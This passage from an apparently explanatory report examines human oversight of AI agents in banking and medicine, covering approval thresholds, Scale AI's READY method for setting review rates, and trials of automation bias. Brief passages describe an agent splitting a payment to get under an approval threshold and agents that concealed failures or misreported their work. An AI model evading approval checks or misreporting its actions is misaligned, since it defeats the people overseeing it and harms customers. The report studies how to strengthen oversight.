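| What the bank records | Old and new numbers, source of the change, time | Data and lending policy used, the agent's reasons, the approver's name and any changes |
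| Later checks | A random sample | Comparison of refusals between groups of customers |
| What the customer can do | Ask for a correction | Appeal to a person |
| If the agent stops | Staff make urgent changes by hand | Loan officers take over |

Internal records should not all be exempt from approval, because changing some of them can enable fraud. Many banks send security codes by text message, so a fraudster who persuades the agent to change a customer's phone number could get into the account. When a phone number protects an account, the agent should need approval, or at least confirmation through the old number, before changing it. The same applies to a supplier's bank details, because a false entry could send the next invoice payment to a fraudster.

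Refusing a loan needs more human attention than approving one, partly because the bank rarely finds out when a refusal was wrong. If an agent approves a bad loan, the borrower eventually stops paying, but if it refuses someone who would have repaid, that person borrows elsewhere or goes without, and the bank's records show nothing unusual. Appeals would reveal some of these errors, and the FSB uses appeals against loan refusals as an example of how customers might contest an AI system's output. But many people don't appeal, especially if they don't know why the bank refused them.

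If a bank refuses 3,000 loan applications a month and a loan officer needs ten minutes to approve each refusal, the work takes 500 hours a month, or between three and four full-time jobs. It would take less staff time to let the agent approve clear cases below a certain amount and pass all the others to a person, so that it could never refuse anyone by itself. Doctronic's system in Utah works roughly this way. The bank would still have to check a sample of the approvals, because a loan that a customer can't repay harms the customer as well as the bank.

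### Principles without numbers

An obvious objection to all this guidance is that it is too vague for anyone to fail. One bank could require its agents to get approval above $50 and another above $50,000, and both could claim to have set a trigger based on risk. The FSB's draft recommends investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, but it gives no approval rate that should prompt an investigation.

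Supervisors have a reasonable case for avoiding fixed numbers. The FSB's practices are for every kind of financial institution, from global banks to small insurers, and a $10,000 payment is trivial for some and serious for others. Models also improve quickly, so a threshold that suited the agents of June 2026 might be too strict or too lax a year later. People also try to get round thresholds. An agent told to avoid delays might even get round a $10,000 threshold by accident, by splitting a $12,000 payment into two of $6,000.

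In its response to the FSB's draft, JPMorgan Chase argued that how much detail firms keep about an agent's actions should be proportionate to the risk, "based on the firm's risk assessment". This would avoid unnecessary record-keeping for harmless agents, but a bank that underestimates a risk could keep too little evidence for anyone to discover the mistake.

International guidance can leave out specific numbers but still require each bank to set its own. Each bank could write down the value above which its agents need approval, the share of planted errors its reviewers must catch and the longest acceptable time for a shutdown. Its supervisor could then check whether the bank meets those standards. Stephen T's response similarly aims to turn aspirations into controls that an examiner can test. Utah has already set a numerical standard for prescriptions. It required more than 98% agreement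 from Legion Health, although it set no pass mark for Doctronic.

Banks might still set themselves easy targets. Supervisors are well placed to address this because they can compare banks that use agents for the same task. The American agencies are already questioning banks of all sizes and could ask each one for its approval triggers and the results of its last shutdown drill.

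## Testing how much human review an agent needs

A bank or hospital that sets its own limits on an agent needs a way to decide what they should be. In September 2026, researchers at Scale AI published a method called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's accuracy when it works alone isn't enough to decide whether to deploy it. If the agent gets 80% of cases right, the organisation also needs to know whether it can identify the other 20% and send them to a person, and what that would cost.

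READY therefore tests the agent and its reviewers together. The aim is to find the oversight policy that reaches a required reliability at the lowest cost:

minimise C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ Y

Here π is the oversight policy and C(π) is the average cost of a case, including people's time. R(π) is the share of cases that are right after any review, or one minus the residual error. Y is the share the organisation requires. The organisation also decides what counts as right, which can include following a procedure as well as reaching the correct answer. Sometimes no policy reaches Y, which is also useful to know.

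The organisation can add a limit on severe failures, ρ(L) ≤ B, where L is the loss from a case, B is the most the organisation will tolerate, and ρ is a way of summarising losses, such as the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Without this limit, a missed kidney injury counts the same as a trivial slip. Chatrath and colleagues didn't apply one in their test. They had only 375 cases for the final check of each policy, so the worst 1% would have been about four cases. Even with no severe failures in 375 cases, they could only have concluded from the rule of three that the true rate was below 0.8%.

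### One question about one patient

In the test, the agent audited hospital records by answering questions about patients' past care. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied each of 25 questions, written with clinicians' help, to 30 patients from one academic medical centre, for a total of 750 cases.

One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Healthy kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood, so a rise in creatinine suggests an injury. The agent has to search the record and do the following:

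1. Find when the scan took place, as opposed to when a doctor ordered it.
2. Establish the patient's baseline creatinine, preferably the lowest value from 3 to 12 months before admission.
3. Look at every creatinine result in the 48 hours after the scan.
4. Check for long-term dialysis or kidney failure, because the usual thresholds don't apply to those patients.
5. Decide whether creatinine rose by at least 0.3 mg/dL, or to at least 1.5 times the baseline.

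The agent then answers yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", cites its evidence and gives its confidence as a percentage.

Suppose the patient's baseline is 0.9 mg/dL, and her results are 1.0 twelve hours after the scan and 1.3 after forty hours. The right answer is yes, because 1.3 is 0.4 above the baseline. An agent that stopped at the first result would answer no. If the hospital sends cases to a clinician when the agent's confidence is below 90%, a clinician would see this case and could correct it if the agent's confidence was 85%, but would not see it if the confidence was 95%.

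An answer of "lack of data" to the audit question is different from escalation. It can be correct, and the hospital can accept it without review if the agent's confidence is high enough.

### Evaluate, choose, then test

In the first phase, the researchers run the agent on every case and score its answers. Because review comes only after the agent has finished, they can test every possible threshold on the same saved answers.

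In the second phase, they choose a threshold using a random half of the cases. Suppose a share c of the cases has confidence at or above the threshold, the agent is right on a share a of those, and a reviewer gets a share h of the remaining cases right. Then:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

A higher threshold usually makes the accepted answers more accurate but sends more cases to the reviewer. Chatrath and colleagues assign every review the same cost, so the policy with the fewest reviews costs the least.

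In the third phase, they freeze the threshold and apply it to the other 375 cases. The policy qualifies only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for R, and not just the estimate of R, reaches the target.

They have to freeze the threshold because one that looks best on 375 cases probably did well partly by luck. If they adjusted it after seeing the second half, they would fit it to the luck in that half too, and would have no fresh cases left to test it on. When the researchers chose thresholds that just met the target on the first half, only 46% of policies qualified on the second, compared with 95% when they aimed five percentage points above the target.

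GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, failed even with that margin. At a target of 76%, its policy sent only 10.9% of cases to a reviewer. Estimated reliability on the second half was 76.2%, but the lower bound of that estimate was 72.5%.

### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

The researchers tested 16 systems and drew attention to two of them. On the first half of the cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Yet to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. The gap was larger at a higher target and almost disappeared at a lower one:

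| Target | Cases reviewed with Claude Sonnet 5 | Cases reviewed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 12.0% | 12.5% (did not qualify) |
| 76% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 80% | 41.6% | 59.2% |

Sonnet 5 needs less review than GPT-5.4 because its confidence is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. Sonnet 5 scored 0.681 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.601. Neither score is impressive, and the best of the 16 systems reached only 0.711.

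The published results contain enough detail to reconstruct what happened to the 375 held-out cases at the 76% target:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to a reviewer | 111 | 147 |
| Agent's errors among them | 50 | 65 |
| Cases accepted without review | 264 | 228 |
| Agent's errors among them | 43 | 50 |
| Errors left if the reviewer gets 90% of her cases right | 54 | 65 |

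The 30% of Sonnet 5's cases selected for human review included 54% of its errors. For GPT-5.4, the 39% of cases selected included 57% of the errors.

The table also shows that Sonnet 5 was more accurate than GPT-5.4 on this half. Sonnet 5 made 93 errors (75.2% accuracy) and GPT-5.4 made 115 (69.3%). This gap can't explain the different thresholds, because the researchers picked the pair and set the thresholds using the first half, where the two systems were almost equally accurate. But their similar accuracy on the first half was partly luck, and a hospital choosing between them should expect Sonnet 5 to be somewhat more accurate as well as easier to supervise.

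An agent with a better confidence signal can still need more human review to reach a given reliability target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were both right on 66.4% of the first half, but Qwen needed a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, even though its confidence signal was better. Qwen's confidence took only certain values, so the nearest usable threshold gave far more reliability than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

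The amount of review can affect the total cost more than the price of the agent does. In the benchmark, Sonnet 5 cost an average of $0.92 per case and GPT-5.4 cost $0.73. If each review costs $20 of a clinician's time, the total is $6.84 per case with Sonnet 5 and $8.57 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 would be cheaper overall only if a review cost less than about $2.

### Calibrated confidence and useful confidence

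An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For example, if an agent gets 80 of 100 answers right at 95% confidence and 70 of 100 right at 75% confidence, the gaps are 15 and 5 points, and the calibration error is their average, 10 points or 0.10.

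Chatrath and colleagues found errors ranging from 0.046 for Sonnet 5, the lowest of the 16 systems, to more than 0.25 for the three Gemini systems. GPT-5.4 had an error of 0.153.

Good calibration isn't enough for choosing which cases to review. An agent that is right 75% of the time and always gives 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use its confidence to decide which cases to check. If an agent gives 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, it is badly calibrated, but reviewing every answer below 98.5% would catch all its errors. READY needs only the order of the cases by confidence. Calibration matters more to a clinician who reads "95%" on a report and has to decide how far to trust it.

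The agent must also use enough different values. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, which left so few possible thresholds that it could qualify at 76% only by sending every case to a person.

No confidence threshold can catch an error that the agent makes with full confidence. In one case, a patient with cirrhosis had fluid in her abdomen that nobody had tested for infection. The right answer was "lack of data", but 13 of the 16 systems gave a definite yes or no, with confidence from 78% to 100%. Overall, every system was more likely to give a definite answer when it should have held back than to hold back when the record settled the question.

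### What the 76% includes

The 76% accuracy target covers all cases together, including those a person reviews. Among the held-out cases, the answers nobody reviewed were, taken alone, right 84% of the time with Sonnet 5 and 78% with GPT-5.4.

This makes the target easier to reach than it sounds. A perfect reviewer who checked a random 29.6% of cases, without using the agent's confidence to choose them, would raise accuracy from 72.5% to about 80.6%. A reviewer who got only 90% of her cases right could still raise it from 72.5% to 76% on average by checking a random 20%.

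The policies in the study needed more review than that because the five-point margin raised the working target to 81%. To reach 81% by random review, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would have to check about 49% of Sonnet 5's cases. The fairest estimate is therefore that using Sonnet 5's confidence to choose cases reduces the share reviewed from about 49% to 30%. For GPT-5.4 the reduction is smaller, from about 48% to 39%.

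A target of 76% is also far below the agreement of more than 98% that Utah required from Legion Health. The two policies beat the target, with estimated reliability of about 86% for Sonnet 5 and 83% for GPT-5.4, but roughly one answer in six or seven would still be wrong.

### The assumed reviewer

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would get 90% of the cases sent for review right, regardless of which agent she was checking or how hard the cases were. No clinician actually reviewed these cases. The paper states this openly and attaches no statistical confidence to that part of the result, but the assumption has a large effect on the findings.

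First, the reviewer's accuracy limits reliability. In these tests the reviewer was 90% accurate and no policy could do better than that, so no amount of review could have reached Utah's 98%. At a target of 85%, all 16 systems needed review of more than 90% of cases, mostly because the margin raised the working target to 90%, which matched the reviewer's accuracy.

The assumption also means that automation lowers reliability. A clinician who reviewed all of 1,000 cases would get 90% right. Sonnet 5's policy would save the hospital 704 of those reviews, but accuracy would fall to 86%. That is about 44 more errors, or one for every 16 reviews saved. With GPT-5.4, there would be one extra error for roughly every eight reviews saved. A manager would probably find these numbers easier to judge than a target of 76%.

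A reviewer can get 90% of cases right while catching fewer than 90% of the errors, because some of the cases sent for review were already right. Sonnet 5 was right on 61 of the 111 cases it sent. If the reviewer never changes a right answer to a wrong one, she has to correct 39 of the other 50, or 78%, to reach 90%. The researchers also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each policy would still qualify, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. To reach those levels, a reviewer would have to catch about 28% of the errors Sonnet 5 sends for review and about 56% of those GPT-5.4 sends. This difference is a much stronger reason to prefer Sonnet 5 than the ten-point difference in workload, because reviewers in practice may miss many errors.

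The 90% figure may be too high for these cases. Clinicians checked a sample of the benchmark's reference answers, which AI systems had produced. They agreed with 91% of the answers overall, but with only 75% of those on which the systems had been split. An agent's low-confidence cases are probably hard in the same way. If reviewers were right on only 75% of them, Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify, but GPT-5.4's wouldn't.

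A hospital could give READY real review results in place of the assumption. At ten minutes a case, a clinician could review Sonnet 5's 111 held-out cases in less than 19 hours.

### Other ways to choose cases

A policy can also use the type of answer to decide which cases to review. Chatrath and colleagues compared a confidence-only policy with one that reviews every answer of "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", plus any yes or no with low confidence. The second policy needed slightly less review, averaging 48.9% of cases against 53.0% over all the systems and targets they tried. They had expected it to waste reviewers' time, since "lack of data" and "medically ambiguous" answers are often correct. At the 76% target, it cut the share of cases reviewed to 21.1% for Sonnet 5 and 31.2% for GPT-5.4, and both systems still qualified.

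It worked because the agents were right on only 49% of these answers, compared with 76% of their yes and no answers. The result went against the researchers' own design. They point out that it might not hold elsewhere, and that a policy free to combine both kinds of information should do better than either.

Another possibility is to run the agent several times on each case. This is the idea behind pass^k, a measure from τ-bench, a 2024 test of agents that deal with simulated users. It is the share of cases that an agent gets right on every one of k attempts:

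pass^k = (1/n) × (number of the n cases right on all k attempts)

Chatrath and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 three times on each of 148 cases. Its average accuracy was 72.7%, and it was right all three times on 64.2% of the cases, a measure called pass^3. If its attempts had been independent, pass^3 would have been about 38% (0.727³). It was much higher because the agent tended to succeed and fail on the same cases each time. On 15.5% of the cases it gave the same wrong answer three times, so asking again wouldn't have revealed the error.

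Pass^k and READY measure different things. Pass^k measures how consistently an agent performs when it works alone, and a low score suggests that leaving it unattended is risky. It doesn't account for reviewers or cost, and it can't show which cases to review once the agent is in use, because nobody yet knows the right answers.

Disagreement between an agent's attempts can be detected without knowing the right answers, so it could help decide which cases a person should review. Opus 4.8 gave the same answer all three times on 79.7% of the cases, and about 81% of those answers were right. If a reviewer with the assumed 90% success rate took the remaining fifth, overall reliability would be about 82%, compared with 76% if the reviewer took a random fifth. This is a rough calculation on a small set with no held-out test. Running the agent three times also triples its cost, though that could still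 be good value if each review costs $20.

### From old records to current work

READY's results depend on the accuracy of its reference answers, most of which came from three AI systems. The systems voted on each case using the full scoring rules. All three agreed on 556 of the 750 cases and split two to one on 183, and clinicians decided the remaining 11. Clinicians also checked a sample of the AI systems' answers. They accepted all 46 unanimous answers but overruled 6 of the 24 majority answers. At those rates, clinicians would overrule about 46 of the 750 reference answers, or 6%.

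The clinicians read the AI systems' reports, not the patient records, so they would have missed anything that all three systems missed. The reliability that READY reports in this study is therefore partly a rate of agreement between AI systems. Voting may have helped GPT-5.5, which came first of the 16 with 76.1%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro also voted and came seventh.

A qualified policy may also fail on a different mix of cases, because average accuracy varied widely by question, from 92% on one about end-of-life care to 37% on one about the severity of pneumonia. The random split put the same 25 questions in both halves, so the held-out test is good evidence about new patients but weak evidence about new questions. Chatrath and colleagues balanced the sample when they built the benchmark and warn against treating it as typical of hospital patients, although the READY paper describes the mix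 of answers as the cohort's natural distribution. Still, under Sonnet 5's policy, the accuracy of unreviewed answers could fall from 84% to 70% before overall reliability dropped below 76%, provided reviewers stayed as good as assumed.

The test has to be run again whenever the model, its tools or the kind of case changes. Running Sonnet 5 on all 750 cases again would cost only about $690, but fresh cases with trustworthy answers are scarce. If a hospital tests every update on the same 375 held-out cases and adjusts the threshold whenever an update fails, it fits the threshold to those cases and they are no longer held out. The hospital also has to know that the model has changed, and a vendor can update it without saying so, as Abridge could during the Wisconsin trial. Chatrath and colleagues recommend monitoring after deployment but leave its design to others.

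The amount of review needed also depends on how success is defined. In a stricter analysis, a right answer counted as a failure if the agent had taken a forbidden shortcut, such as treating the time of a doctor's order as the time of the procedure. This raised the average share of cases needing review from 53.0% to 69.8%. According to the paper's text, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 both become undeployable under this definition, but in its results table both still qualify, with 46.9% and 41.6% of cases needing review. Going by the table, the gap between them is about half as large as in the main comparison.

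All of this concerns an agent that answers questions about the past. A refund agent changes things as it works, so a person who steps in halfway may change everything that follows. The researchers can't test a policy for when a person steps in by replaying saved runs. They would have to run the agent again under each policy, live or in a simulation, and they haven't yet published such a test.

### Scale AI's interest in the result

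Scale AI stands to gain if companies adopt READY, because it is building a series of benchmarks around the method. It also lists PSEBench, which has 5,074 cases on sorting reports of harm to patients. In *Introducing READY*, Xue, Chatrath and Zhu promise benchmarks for financial services. The company therefore has a reason to emphasise how little ordinary accuracy scores show.

The launch post exaggerates the difference between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5. It introduces their comparison with the claim that identical scores can lead to "opposite deployment verdicts", but both systems qualified. The paper contains a better example. GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 each got 75.7% of the first half of the cases right, but at the 76% target, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 qualified with review of 21–22% of cases, while GLM-5.2 failed to qualify.

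The paper is much more careful than the post and reports several results that make the method look less tidy. Its testbed is open and runs on Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, so outsiders can check the work if they get access to the patient records. A bank could also apply the method to its own cases without buying anything from Scale AI. It would need several hundred past cases with answers it trusts, and reviewers willing to have their accuracy measured.

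## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Scale AI's test assumed that clinicians would correctly judge 90% of the cases they reviewed. Experiments with real doctors suggest that this figure is optimistic. To catch an error, a reviewer needs time, independent information, skill and the authority to refuse.

Suppose a bank's agent drafts a credit assessment that leaves out one of the borrower's loans. To catch the omission, the credit officer needs more than the two minutes it takes to read the draft. She also needs the borrower's accounts, because the draft looks complete without the loan, and she has to know where in the accounts such a loan might appear. If she finds it an hour before the deal closes, she must be able to stop the deal without being blamed for the delay.

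Human review of an AI agent's work can fail in several ways. A manager can set a quota that leaves reviewers two minutes per draft. Reviewers may see only the information the AI collected, as Utah's physicians did when they judged prescription renewals. Their skills may fade if the agent handles all the ordinary cases. And if they must justify refusals in writing but not approvals, they will probably refuse less often.

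Automation bias can cause even a reviewer who has all four to fail to catch AI errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, such as missing the loan, in which people fail to act because the system didn't prompt them.

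### A trial with deliberate errors

In summer 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested whether doctors would notice bad advice from a language model. The 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

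Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three had errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, physicians with flawed advice got the diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so those who read the bad advice may have done even worse. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case and recent training in this problem, which few reviewers in a busy clinic will have.

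The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap could come from sound advice helping the control group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals which suggests that bad advice also does harm, because wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy below its level without AI. The paper also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

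Half of the recommendations in the flawed group's cases contained errors, probably a far higher rate than a current model would have on simple cases. But *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of the safety of AI medical advice, warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors without noticing them.

Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors, but they still miss too many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

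| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right, far below the catch rate that Scale AI's assumption implies.

All these experiments tested health professionals, and bank analysts or exam markers might do better or worse. The tutors who supervised Google's LearnLM often changed its drafts, but nobody planted errors to find out what they missed.

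### Evidence that looks independent

Citations that seem to support an AI's advice can make reviewers more likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with its help. When the advice came with a citation that seemed to support it, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

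The citation may not have caused the whole drop, because the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and someone already persuaded by wrong advice may read its source more generously. Explanations can have a similar effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

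Reviewers may do better when they also see an assessment of the AI's reliability from another source. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) planted errors in three of six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations and randomly assigned 72 physicians to two groups. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

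That is a worthwhile gain from a simple measure, though the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Other models may also spot deliberate errors more easily than natural ones, because models often make the same mistakes, as they did in Scale AI's benchmark.

Doctors in ordinary practice may also be less suggestible than these experiments imply. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot. But the trial didn't include deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show how many errors they would have caught.

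### Loss of skill

Reviewers who rarely do the work themselves may become worse at judging it. The best-known evidence comes from Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how they performed without AI after getting used to it.

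According to The Hospitalist, four centres introduced AI tools for finding polyps at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without them. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the tools were introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop.

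The main objection is that the study compared a later period with an earlier one, and the patients, workload or staff could have changed between them. Random assignment makes the colonoscopies with and without AI comparable only within the later period. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no similar centres without AI to show whether it would have happened anyway.

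Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The researchers, quoted in Scientific American, suggest that doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without AI. That lapse of attention might recover in a few weeks if the AI were withdrawn completely, whereas lost skill would take practice to rebuild. Adenomas are missed in either case, but a hospital needs to know which problem it has. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says that more studies are needed and that nobody has an established solution.

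*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial covering 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, found no such decline. Less experienced doctors' polyp detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. When they worked without it again, the rate was 36.3%, slightly higher than at the start, although this difference could be due to chance. Experienced doctors did not measurably benefit from AI, so they may never have depended on it. With only 13 doctors, the trial may have been too small to detect a modest loss of skill.

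On this evidence, skill loss is a real possibility but not an established effect. The evidence for automation bias is much stronger.

### Agents that outpace their reviewers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents make it even harder for people to catch errors. A doctor who consults a chatbot has one answer to judge, while someone supervising an agent has to follow its plan, its choice of tools, the data it passes between them and the results, often faster than they can read it all. The agent also repeatedly asks for permission, and after enough harmless requests people approve without looking, which the paper calls "approval fatigue".

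If a refund agent handles 200 cases a day in 15 steps each, a reviewer has 3,000 steps to check. At ten seconds per step, that would take her more than eight hours. In practice she would read the agent's summaries instead, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures or gave misleading accounts of what they had done. They also describe experienced software developers who treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

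In a long chain of actions, an early mistake can shape later steps. If an agent processing a refund opens the wrong customer's account at step two, the next 13 steps may all make sense for that customer, and the person who approves the payment at the end sees a consistent record. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) makes a similar point about wrong judgments that agents carry into execution and further planning.

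Mitchell and colleagues draw on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automation leaves human operators least prepared to step in when it matters most. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that if developers train agents on users' approvals, tired reviewers could teach agents to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

The position paper reports no experiment of its own, and the evidence supports some of its claims better than others. The experiments with doctors clearly show that people accept wrong advice, but the participants were judging single answers and, in Pakistan, had plenty of time. None of these experiments varied an agent's speed or the length of its chain of actions, so the claim that greater speed and longer chains weaken review further is plausible but not demonstrated. The colonoscopy studies give mixed support to the claim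 that skills fade. The training loop, which the paper calls "potential", is the most speculative part.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a web page is much easier than following an agent's plan as the agent carries it out. This is a fair point, but deployers can change how people respond to AI, as a group of clinics in Kenya found when they used it to check clinicians' work.

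### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda's AI Consult uses GPT-4o to review the record as the officer fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red alert for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can still ignore the advice and makes the final decision.

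*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025 (the two groups add up to 39,579). Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Then 108 outside physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

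In the first month, officers often ignored the red alerts. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, even though only one group could see the alerts. Penda made the software faster, then began an active rollout in March. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and each officer saw how her rate of unresolved alerts compared with her peers'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other.

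| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction during the active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues take the difference between the two periods as evidence that active rollout helped. It probably did, but faster software may explain some of the improvement, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap.

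Officers also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and hardly changed in the other group. This is encouraging given concerns about deskilling, although officers may partly have learned to write notes that satisfy the AI.

The ratings have weaknesses too. Physicians judged the written records, so an officer could score better by documenting the same care more fully. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

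Raters found a treatment error in about a third of the visits where the tool's final feedback on treatment was a green tick. An officer who took the tick to mean there was no problem would be making the omission error described earlier.

### Whether patients got better

In a later trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, emergency care or a missed diagnosis.

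Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this could easily be chance (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). That equals about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The adjustment matters because one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the others. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

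This result is consistent with the earlier study, because many errors in a record never harm anyone and most patients in primary care recover anyway. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool. It began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

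Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and found 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified 72% of the time.

This is almost the opposite of automation bias. It probably happens because people tend to do whatever takes less effort. Accepting an AI's draft is easier than rewriting it, but when the AI objects to a decision, leaving the decision alone is easier than changing it. Penda found during testing that officers had often already told the patient what would happen next and felt awkward changing it. If this is right, deployers shouldn't expect that having AI review people's decisions will easily solve the problem of people accepting AI output without checking it.

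### Measures that a deployer can test

The most direct way to learn whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some, as Hsu and colleagues propose for banks' AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate, since a reviewer who caught 30 of them could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 46% to 72%. Pooling results across a team would narrow that range.

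Errors planted to test reviewers should resemble real mistakes, ideally ones the agent made that someone later found. They should also be rare. If the agent gets 2% of cases wrong and the deployer plants errors in another 5%, the reviewer sees errors more than three times as often as usual and may become more alert.

Deployers should also record how often reviewers change an output. Planted errors make that figure easier to interpret. If reviewers correct 4% of real outputs and catch half of the planted errors, the agent's error rate is about 8%, and about 4% of outputs still contain errors after review. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that every change reviewers make corrects a real error.

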